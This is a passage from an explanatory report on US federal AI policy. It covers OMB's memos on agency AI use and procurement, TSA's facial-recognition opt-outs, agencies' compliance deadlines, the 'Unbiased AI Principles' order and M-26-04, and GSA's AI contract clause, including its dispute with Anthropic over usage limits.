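On one reading, OMB mostly removed repetition. M-24-10 covered discrimination in the impact assessment, in a separate practice on equity and in the rules on monitoring. Civil rights laws bind agencies regardless of the memos, and M-25-21 still directs agencies to mitigate unlawful discrimination. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology criticizes agencies' compliance but says in FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* that the new memo kept a significant number of the earlier practices, which Anex-Ries takes as a sign of broad support for safeguards.

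On the other reading, the cuts removed duties that nothing else in the memo replaces. The invented example supports this view, because a law against discrimination does not by itself make an agency compare error rates before it deploys a model, and an agency that doesn't compare them may not know it has a problem. The narrower focus on unlawful discrimination also matters because, three weeks after OMB issued M-25-21, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, directing agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact. A practice has a disparate impact when it harms one group more than another without any intent to discriminate, as the fraud model does.

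The streamlining argument holds for the monitoring rules, which still mention civil rights violations in the 2025 text. It does not explain why that text dropped testing by group and notice to people harmed.

### The opt-out at airport checkpoints

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that screens airline passengers, uses machines that compare a traveler's face with the photo on their ID. When OMB issued M-24-10, the White House promised in *Vice President Harris Announces OMB Policy to Advance Governance* (2024) that travelers could still decline the scan "without any delay or losing their place in line".

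In Nextgov/FCW's *How TSA's opt-outs for biometric screenings informed White House AI policy* (2024), a TSA spokesperson said the agency had let travelers decline the scan since it first deployed the machines, and had shared its experience with OMB. More than 80 airports had the machines by then. TSA relied on signs and screens to tell travelers that the scan was optional, and said the machine overwrote each photo when it scanned the next passenger.

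Travelers did not always find it easy to decline facial recognition. In 2023 an officer at Reagan National Airport wrongly told Senator Jeff Merkley that declining would cause significant delays, according to Biometric Update's *Lawmakers target TSA facial recognition expansion*. The Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, called for a dedicated complaints procedure after gathering feedback from hundreds of travelers at 91 airports, according to Biometric Update's *Report calls for halt to TSA's facial recognition experiment*. Fight for the Future's campaign page, *Stop the Spread of Facial Recognition at Airports*, cites the league's figures that officers had not informed 99 percent of the travelers of their rights and that 51 percent were unable or too uncomfortable to opt out. Feedback to an advocacy group is unlikely to represent all passengers, and some travelers whom no officer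 informed may have seen a sign.

The BL:UF's *TSA's Face Scan Is Optional* (2026) gives further evidence of the same problem. It reports that a federal oversight board found in May 2025 that TSA does not clearly tell travelers they can decline the scan, and that TSA's own testing found a gap in match rates for Black travelers, the kind of disparity that M-24-10 directed agencies to look for.

OMB removed the general opt-out requirement in 2025, but TSA kept its own opt-out policy. Travelers can still refuse a face scan, almost certainly without major repercussions, according to *You don't have to let TSA scan your face* (Miller, 2026). TSA's face-scanning cameras have spread to hundreds of airports, and Touchless ID, a separate opt-in program, operates at 65 (van der Velde, *TSA's face scan is two programs*, 2026). In June 2026, TSA had self-service gates at three major airports for passengers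 in Touchless ID or PreCheck (ABC News, *New self-service TSA ID checks at some airports could help save time*, 2026).

### Waivers, extensions and pilots

Both memos let an agency's chief AI officer (CAIO) waive one or more practices for a particular AI use. The CAIO must conclude in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system, that compliance would increase risks to safety or rights overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The CAIO cannot delegate the decision and must report it to OMB within 30 days. M-24-10 also let the CAIO waive the opt-out if the human alternative would be less fair or if offering it would impose undue hardship on the agency.

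Civil liberties groups expected agencies to overuse these powers. The Brennan Center (2024) criticized the "expansive discretion" they gave agencies, and the Policing Project's *White House AI Policy* (2024) said the memo's effect would depend on law enforcement agencies following it in good faith. Some agencies have set a stricter standard. The National Archives, for example, allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

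In 2024 an agency could also ask OMB for an extension of up to one year. It had to apply by October 15, explain why it could not comply, describe how it was limiting the risks in the meantime, and present a plan for full compliance. OMB would not renew an extension.

M-25-21 has no extensions, but it exempts pilot programs from the minimum practices. The CAIO must certify each pilot and track it centrally, and the pilot must be "of limited scale and duration". OMB set no maximum number of users or months. People who may interact with the AI should be able to opt in and out when possible, and the agency must still apply the minimum practices where practicable. In 2024, OMB encouraged pilots as a final stage of testing, with strong safeguards, but did not exempt them.

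### The December 2024 deadline

By mid-December 2024, OMB had granted extensions for 206 (91 percent) of the 227 AI uses then flagged as needing safeguards. According to the *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*, agencies most often needed more time to conduct independent evaluations, mitigate emerging risks and complete impact assessments. OMB considered their reasons, their plans for limiting risk, and whether switching off the AI would interrupt critical government work.

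The extensions could have run until December 2025, but OMB replaced the memo in April 2025 and gave agencies a new 365-day period to comply. Agencies therefore had 16 months beyond the original deadline to complete a shorter list of practices.

### The April 2026 deadline

FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done by the April 3, 2026 deadline and checked their answers against the inventories. The results below come from its article.

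| Agency | What it did | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | Applied all the practices to its one high-impact use; paused or stopped non-compliant uses | Nothing reported |
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the safeguard entries for 90 deployed uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment | Nothing reported |
| NASA | Removed non-compliant uses; said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards | Independent review and monitoring procedures |
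| State | Retired one high-impact pilot; applied some practices to two other uses | Information on appeals |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one use as not high-impact | Some practices for its one deployed high-impact use |
| Energy | Reclassified two Microsoft Copilot uses as not high-impact | No deployed high-impact uses left |

Agencies rarely issued waivers. FedScoop describes one, for a Los Alamos National Laboratory tool that searches documents for lessons learned. The Energy Department waived the tool's independent review, although the tool did not need one because the department had classed it as not high-impact.

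Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and DHS had neither published updated inventories nor answered FedScoop's questions. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* reports that the FBI, which is part of Justice, had nine high-impact uses, including facial recognition, and had not completed the required impact assessments when it published its 2025 inventory. DHS had been working through a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of Brookings told FedScoop this was no excuse because the department had known about the deadline.

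FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that DHS's July update filled in most of the missing safeguard information. Some of the other changes are hard to explain. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had been using a tool for reading license plates since September 2025, but in the new inventory it relabeled the tool a pilot, which could exempt it from the practices. ICE also deleted the tool's safeguard entries, all of which had read "in-progress". Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travelers without giving a reason and deleted its published safeguard information.

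DHS also retired three high-impact tools. One was ICE's "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated noncitizens from one to five on how likely they were to abscond while their cases were pending. Another was a résumé-screening tool that ICE had deployed only in January 2026. The third helped the Coast Guard find people in distress in the water. The retirements show that agencies do stop using high-impact AI, but not that the memo caused them to stop. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that the Hurricane Score had simply not been useful.

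### Do the rules bind?

The April deadline led some agencies to act. Labor says it paused or stopped every use that fell short, and Veterans Affairs filled in missing entries. But these are the agencies' own reports, and one cannot tell from a completed entry how good the underlying test or assessment was.

ICE agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and identify them by matching their faces against a database. The app was already in use in January 2026, but FedScoop reported that ICE had not yet finished the impact assessment or identified the app's potential impacts. M-25-21 calls for an assessment before deployment, although it gave agencies until April to document their compliance. DHS published no update for another three months after that, so the public could not tell during that time whether the app met the requirements or should have been switched off.

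OMB can check compliance through the yearly inventory, periodic accountability reviews or direct requests to an agency. In 2024 it could also refuse an extension, which would have forced an agency to comply, waive the practice or stop using the AI. It gave up that power in 2025. Agency officials now decide for themselves whether a use is high-impact, whether it is a pilot and whether it deserves a waiver. FedScoop reported no penalty for any department that missed the April deadline.

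The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that President Trump created in January 2025, raises the same problem. On paper M-25-21 applies to DOGE, because OMB counts the Executive Office of the President, where DOGE is based, as an agency, and the memo covers AI that anyone uses on an agency's behalf. In June 2025 ProPublica reported that a DOGE engineer at Veterans Affairs had written an AI tool that flagged more than 2,000 contracts for possible cancellation. The tool read only the beginning of each contract and got many of their values wrong.

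Canceling contracts is not on the list of presumed high-impact uses, so the department had to apply the safeguards only if the tool met the definition of high-impact AI. If employees independently reviewed each contract, the tool could have fallen outside that definition. ProPublica's report does not establish whether anyone at the department considered whether the definition applied.

### Bills to write the requirements into law

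A statute could keep a future OMB from dropping the safeguards. In 2024, Congress considered two broad bills on agencies' use of AI, the Senate's PREPARED for AI Act and the House's Federal AI Governance and Transparency Act. Committees approved both, but neither passed before that Congress ended in January 2025.

Senators also proposed a bill in 2023 that would have ended TSA's use of facial recognition at airports within three months. Merkley and two Republican colleagues then proposed amending an aviation bill to require only that TSA let travelers opt out. TSA opposed the amendment even though it matched the agency's own policy, according to *TSA fought proposal to require facial recognition opt-outs at airports*.

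The Traveler Privacy Protection Act of 2025 would go further than an opt-out by having a person check each traveler's ID by default and letting TSA scan only the faces of those who opted in. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, and three other organizations endorsed the bill before a Senate committee vote scheduled for that July. Biometric Update's *Clash over TSA biometric expansion heats up* reports that the bill failed to advance, and Congress had not restricted the program by late August 2026, according to The BL:UF. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in January 2027.

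## Buying AI under the memos

Agencies buy much of their AI, and an agency can't apply the minimum practices to a product it can't examine. Suppose the agency in the fraud example had bought its model from a company. To write the impact assessment, it would need to know what data the company used to train the model. To test the model, it would need access to the system and time to run old claims through it. If the contract provides for neither the information nor the testing, the company can refuse, and the agency must waive those practices or stop using the model.

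OMB has separate memos on purchasing. The first was M-24-18, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Young, 2024). M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), replaced it. Both carry out the Advancing American AI Act's requirement that OMB find a way to make AI contracts follow its rules on use.

### Which contracts the memos reach

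Both memos exempt intelligence agencies, national security systems and AI that a contractor chooses to use while doing other work. They also exempt common commercial products that contain some AI, as long as the product is widely available to the public and has substantial purposes other than AI. A word processor that corrects spelling is exempt, but one that an agency buys mainly for its AI features probably isn't.

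| | M-24-18 | M-25-22 |
|---|---|---|
| Issued | September 24, 2024 | April 3, 2025 |
| New contracts | Solicitations from March 23, 2025 | Solicitations from September 30, 2025 |
| Renewals and extensions | After March 23, 2025 | After September 30, 2025 |
| Existing contracts for AI that needs safeguards | Had to comply by December 1, 2024 | No separate deadline |

OMB replaced M-24-18 11 days after its general rules took effect. For almost six months after that, agencies could issue AI solicitations that neither memo's contract rules covered, although the rules on use still applied to whatever they bought. The last row of the table matters more in the long run, because an agency that uses high-impact AI under an old contract may have no right to the vendor's information until the contract comes up for renewal.

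### A purchase from start to finish

The agency first convenes a team with expertise in areas such as procurement, security, privacy, civil rights and law. The team lists the risks, identifies the uses it can reasonably foresee, and makes an initial judgment about whether any of those uses is likely to be high-impact. This judgment is easy for a fraud model but hard for a general chatbot, because an employee might later use the chatbot to screen job applicants. In 2024 OMB also asked each chief AI officer (CAIO) for two reports on how the agency would coordinate its purchases. M-25-22 drops the reports and gives agencies 270 days to update their procedures.

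M-25-22 also misstates the test for high-impact AI. A footnote describes it as AI whose output is "the primary basis" for a decision, while M-25-21, which it cites, says "a principal basis". A buyer who relies on the footnote could overlook a high-impact use and fail to ask for the information the agency will need.

The next step is market research, in which OMB encourages agencies to consider companies new to government work and to see products demonstrated in conditions close to real use. In both memos, OMB prefers that agencies describe the result they want rather than prescribe a method. The agency buying a fraud model could specify the share of fraudulent claims the model must catch and the highest acceptable rate of false alarms, and let bidders choose the technique.

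M-24-18 had special rules for two kinds of product. Contracts for facial recognition and similar tools were to address accuracy across different groups and whether the vendor had collected its training data lawfully. Vendors of general-purpose generative AI for agency-wide use had to make realistic synthetic images, audio and video identifiable as AI-generated, for example with watermarks. M-25-22 leaves out both sets of rules. In their place, OMB promised "playbooks" for specific types of AI.

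When practicable, the agency tells bidders in the solicitation whether the use is or may become high-impact and what documentation they must supply. M-24-18 listed eight categories of information that agencies had to consider requiring. One was performance for different demographic groups, which would have revealed the gap in false alarms in the fraud example. Others were the origin of the training data and any overlap between that data and the data used for testing. M-25-22 has no such list and says only that agencies should, for example, get enough information to complete an impact assessment.

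Before choosing a product, the agency must test it as far as practicable. The contract must then let the agency keep evaluating the AI. The vendor should not be able to see the data used in these tests, since it could otherwise tune its product to them. Both memos include these terms, but OMB cut or loosened several others.

| Contract term | M-24-18 | M-25-22 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious AI incidents | Vendor reports them within 72 hours or another timely period, where practicable | No equivalent |
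| Tests for discrimination | Vendor supplies results, where appropriate | No equivalent |
| Disclosing test results | Contract may not stop the agency | Contract may not stop the agency from disclosing them internally |
| New AI features | Agency should require advance notice | Agency should consider requiring advance notice |

The first two terms in the table applied to AI that needed safeguards. Without the first term, an agency that doesn't negotiate a reporting duty itself may learn of a dangerous malfunction only through its own monitoring.

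Once the contract is running, the agency must watch for new risks to privacy and civil rights. It should also check periodically whether the product is still worth its cost and, where feasible, decide in advance what would make it stop using the AI. As it did in 2024, OMB encourages agencies to require vendors to restore an earlier version if an update performs badly. When an agency decides not to extend a contract, it should promptly agree with the vendor on how and in what format to transfer its data, and when its access will end. M-24-18 had told agencies to settle these matters when they wrote the contract.

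### Data, dependence on one vendor and American AI

M-25-22 requires agencies to have a process to ensure that contracts permanently bar vendors from using non-public government data or the AI's outputs to train commercial products without the agency's explicit consent. M-24-18 had presented a similar ban as a best practice.

Agencies must also include contract terms that keep the cost of changing vendors from becoming prohibitive. These terms can cover moving data and models to another system, passing on technical knowledge, and making prices clear. OMB suggests favoring vendors that avoid minimum spending commitments and exclusive discounts.

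The preference for American AI was new in 2025. M-25-22 makes it policy to maximize the use of AI "developed and produced in the United States", as far as the law allows. It doesn't explain how to classify an American product built on a foreign model.

### Who can share the code

Contract terms also affect an agency's ability to share its AI. M-24-10 told agencies to publish their custom-developed AI code as open source, including models and their weights, the numerical values a model learns in training. OMB allowed exceptions in four situations:

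- law or regulation restricts sharing, for example under patent or export rules
- sharing would create an identifiable risk to national security, confidentiality, privacy, or the public's rights or safety
- a contract prevents the agency from sharing
- sharing would put the agency's mission, operations or systems at risk

Agencies also had to release data used to develop AI when the open government data law required it. OMB kept a sharing requirement in M-25-21.

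Under the third exception, an agency's own negotiators can determine whether it has to share anything. Say an agency pays a company to adapt a commercial language model using benefit claims. The company owns the original model, so the agency can't publish it. The agency can share the adapted weights and the surrounding code only if the contract gives it the necessary rights. The claims are private, and the agency would also have to withhold the adapted weights if outsiders could extract the claims from them. M-25-22 mentions rights to code and models as one protection against dependence on a vendor, but does not require them in every contract.

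### The order on "woke AI" and M-26-04

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It tells agencies that any large language models (LLMs) they buy must follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". LLMs are the type of AI behind chatbots. On December 11, three weeks after the order's deadline, OMB issued M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), to carry out the order.

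The first principle, truth-seeking, requires an LLM to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires that an LLM not manipulate its answers to favor an ideology. Its developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an example of an ideological dogma, but OMB left that example out of its version of the principle.

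In every solicitation for an LLM, an agency must ask the vendor for four things:

- an acceptable use policy, which describes appropriate and inappropriate uses
- a summary of the model, the system or its data, often called a "card", with information such as how the developer trained and tested it
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

An agency can ask for more if its planned use calls for it, as a chatbot for the public might. It can request the system prompt (the standing instructions that shape a model's answers), the results of bias tests, and details of content filters and any changes a reseller made. It can also ask about training done abroad and changes made to satisfy foreign regulators. OMB advises agencies to avoid demanding model weights or similarly sensitive technical data where practicable.

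M-26-04 applies to any LLM an agency buys, including one inside a larger software product. It exempts national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to apply it there. It also exempts models available under a free open-source license, but agencies should still check them before use. Agencies decide whether to apply the requirements to LLMs they build and to other types of AI.

The requirements took effect immediately for new solicitations and orders. Where practicable, agencies should also add them to existing contracts, at the latest before extending those contracts. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give employees a way to report violations. Contracts should make the requirements material to eligibility and payment, so that an agency can terminate the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Under the executive order, the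 vendor then pays for removing the system. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB's director extends it.

### How the Department of Energy applied it

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers, came out on May 8, about two months after the deadline. It requires an impact assessment before most AI solicitations and sorts AI into low, moderate and high impact. A high-impact purchase needs the chief AI officer's written agreement and legal and cybersecurity review.

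Besides requiring documents, the department's standard clause requires the contractor to ensure that the AI's default answers don't favor or disadvantage any party, ideology or viewpoint. The contractor must test for ideological and demographic bias, fix material problems at its own expense, and check every year that the system still complies. One test uses "prompt pairs". A tester might ask a model to praise a Republican senator and then a Democratic one, and see whether it treats both requests alike. If the contractor doesn't fix a violation within a set period, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system, record the failure in the contractor's performance history or seek to terminate the contract. The contractor must impose the same terms on all its subcontractors.

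In other respects the letter covers less than M-26-04. It applies only where AI is a "predominant function" of a purchase, and it gives Microsoft Office as an example of a product that may be exempt. M-26-04 has no exemption for common commercial products. For now, the department also excluded the contracts under which outside organizations run most of its national laboratories, because it found the policy hard to apply to research.

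### Can a contract require neutrality?

OMB set no test or passing score for neutrality, so two agencies could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Comparing a model's answers to paired prompts helps only when both prompts should get similar answers. If a user asks about two economic policies and the evidence strongly favors one, a truthful answer will look one-sided. Jessica Tillipman, who directs government procurement law studies at George Washington University, called the requirement unworkable "both technically and contractually" in FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026).

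The memo's mandatory rules also leave out image generators, although two of the three incidents the order describes involve images. In one, a model changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Pope. The rules cover LLMs, which the order defines by their ability to produce language. For image generators, OMB tells agencies to use the guidance "where practicable".

The main defense of M-26-04 is that it bans no particular model and mostly asks for documents that developers already produce. The order tells OMB to avoid excessive detail and let vendors comply in different ways. It also lets a vendor satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or test results, so a company can keep a contested judgment in its product if it discloses that judgment.

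That defense holds for the memo's minimum requirements. It is weaker for truth-seeking, which the order does not let vendors satisfy by disclosure, and for clauses like the Department of Energy's, which regulate the answers themselves. It also doesn't help a reseller whose supplier won't share the documents. OMB recognizes that problem and tells agencies to consider a vendor's position in the supply chain.

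### Government-wide deals and the Anthropic dispute

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that many agencies can use. Under its OneGov program, it deals directly with technology companies on behalf of the whole government. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to offer agencies their chatbots for $1. Such prices let agencies try AI cheaply, but an agency that builds its work around a product may find it hard to leave when the discount ends. M-25-22's terms on switching vendors are meant to prevent this. GSA later extended the program to a small business in Maryland, which will offer discounts through September 2028, according to Konkel (2026) in *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*.

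In early 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department raised the question of who decides how the government may use a model it has bought. The department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The administration then ordered agencies to stop using the company's products. OMB's memos did not settle the question, because they exempt national security systems and because M-26-04 requires vendors to hand over their acceptable use policies without saying whether the government must follow them.

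GSA took a position on that question soon afterward in a draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) links the clause to the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic". The draft would have let agencies use a contractor's AI for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the AI from refusing requests on the basis of the vendor's discretionary policies. It also repeated the neutrality principle but left out the exception for judgments that users request or can readily see. That omission would have removed the allowance for disclosure that M-26-04's defenders rely on.

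Companies objected, particularly to the draft's broad scope and its ban on foreign AI (Jenner & Block, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). GSA published a new version in June that pulled back from the sweeping license, protected trade secrets and gave vendors a chance to fix violations before termination (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). The Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, welcomed some of the changes but asked for a phased start and said developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, could not meet some of the duties (PSC, 2026). Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule.

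GSA released the final clause in late September and made it effective on October 19, 2026. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the main changes.

| Subject | March draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| AI covered | All AI systems | LLM products that the government buys |
| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Requirements on foreign control, which contractors need not pass down to fully open models |
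| Neutrality | Both principles | "Reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity |
| Vendor's liability for removal costs | No cap | At most 25 percent of the affected order |
| Suspending the AI | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |

A model is fully open if its developer publishes its code and data as well as its weights. The exception does not cover models whose developers publish only the weights.

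The final clause also protects information about how the government uses AI. A series of prompts about one company, for example, could reveal an investigation even if no single prompt did. The clause overrides conflicting commercial terms, and contractors must report material violations within 72 hours, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). GSA planned to add the clause on November 6 to the Multiple Award Schedule, its catalog of pre-negotiated contracts.

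The final clause keeps the term "unbiased AI principles" only in a requirement that contractors supply related documents and test methods on request. It also lets the government test an LLM for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase it does not define. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told FedScoop that officials could use the phrase to reject content they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology thought an official could still pressure a vendor for political reasons, but considered the final clause much less open to abuse than earlier drafts. GSA adopted the clause as a temporary departure from its regulations and has not yet set dates for a formal rulemaking.
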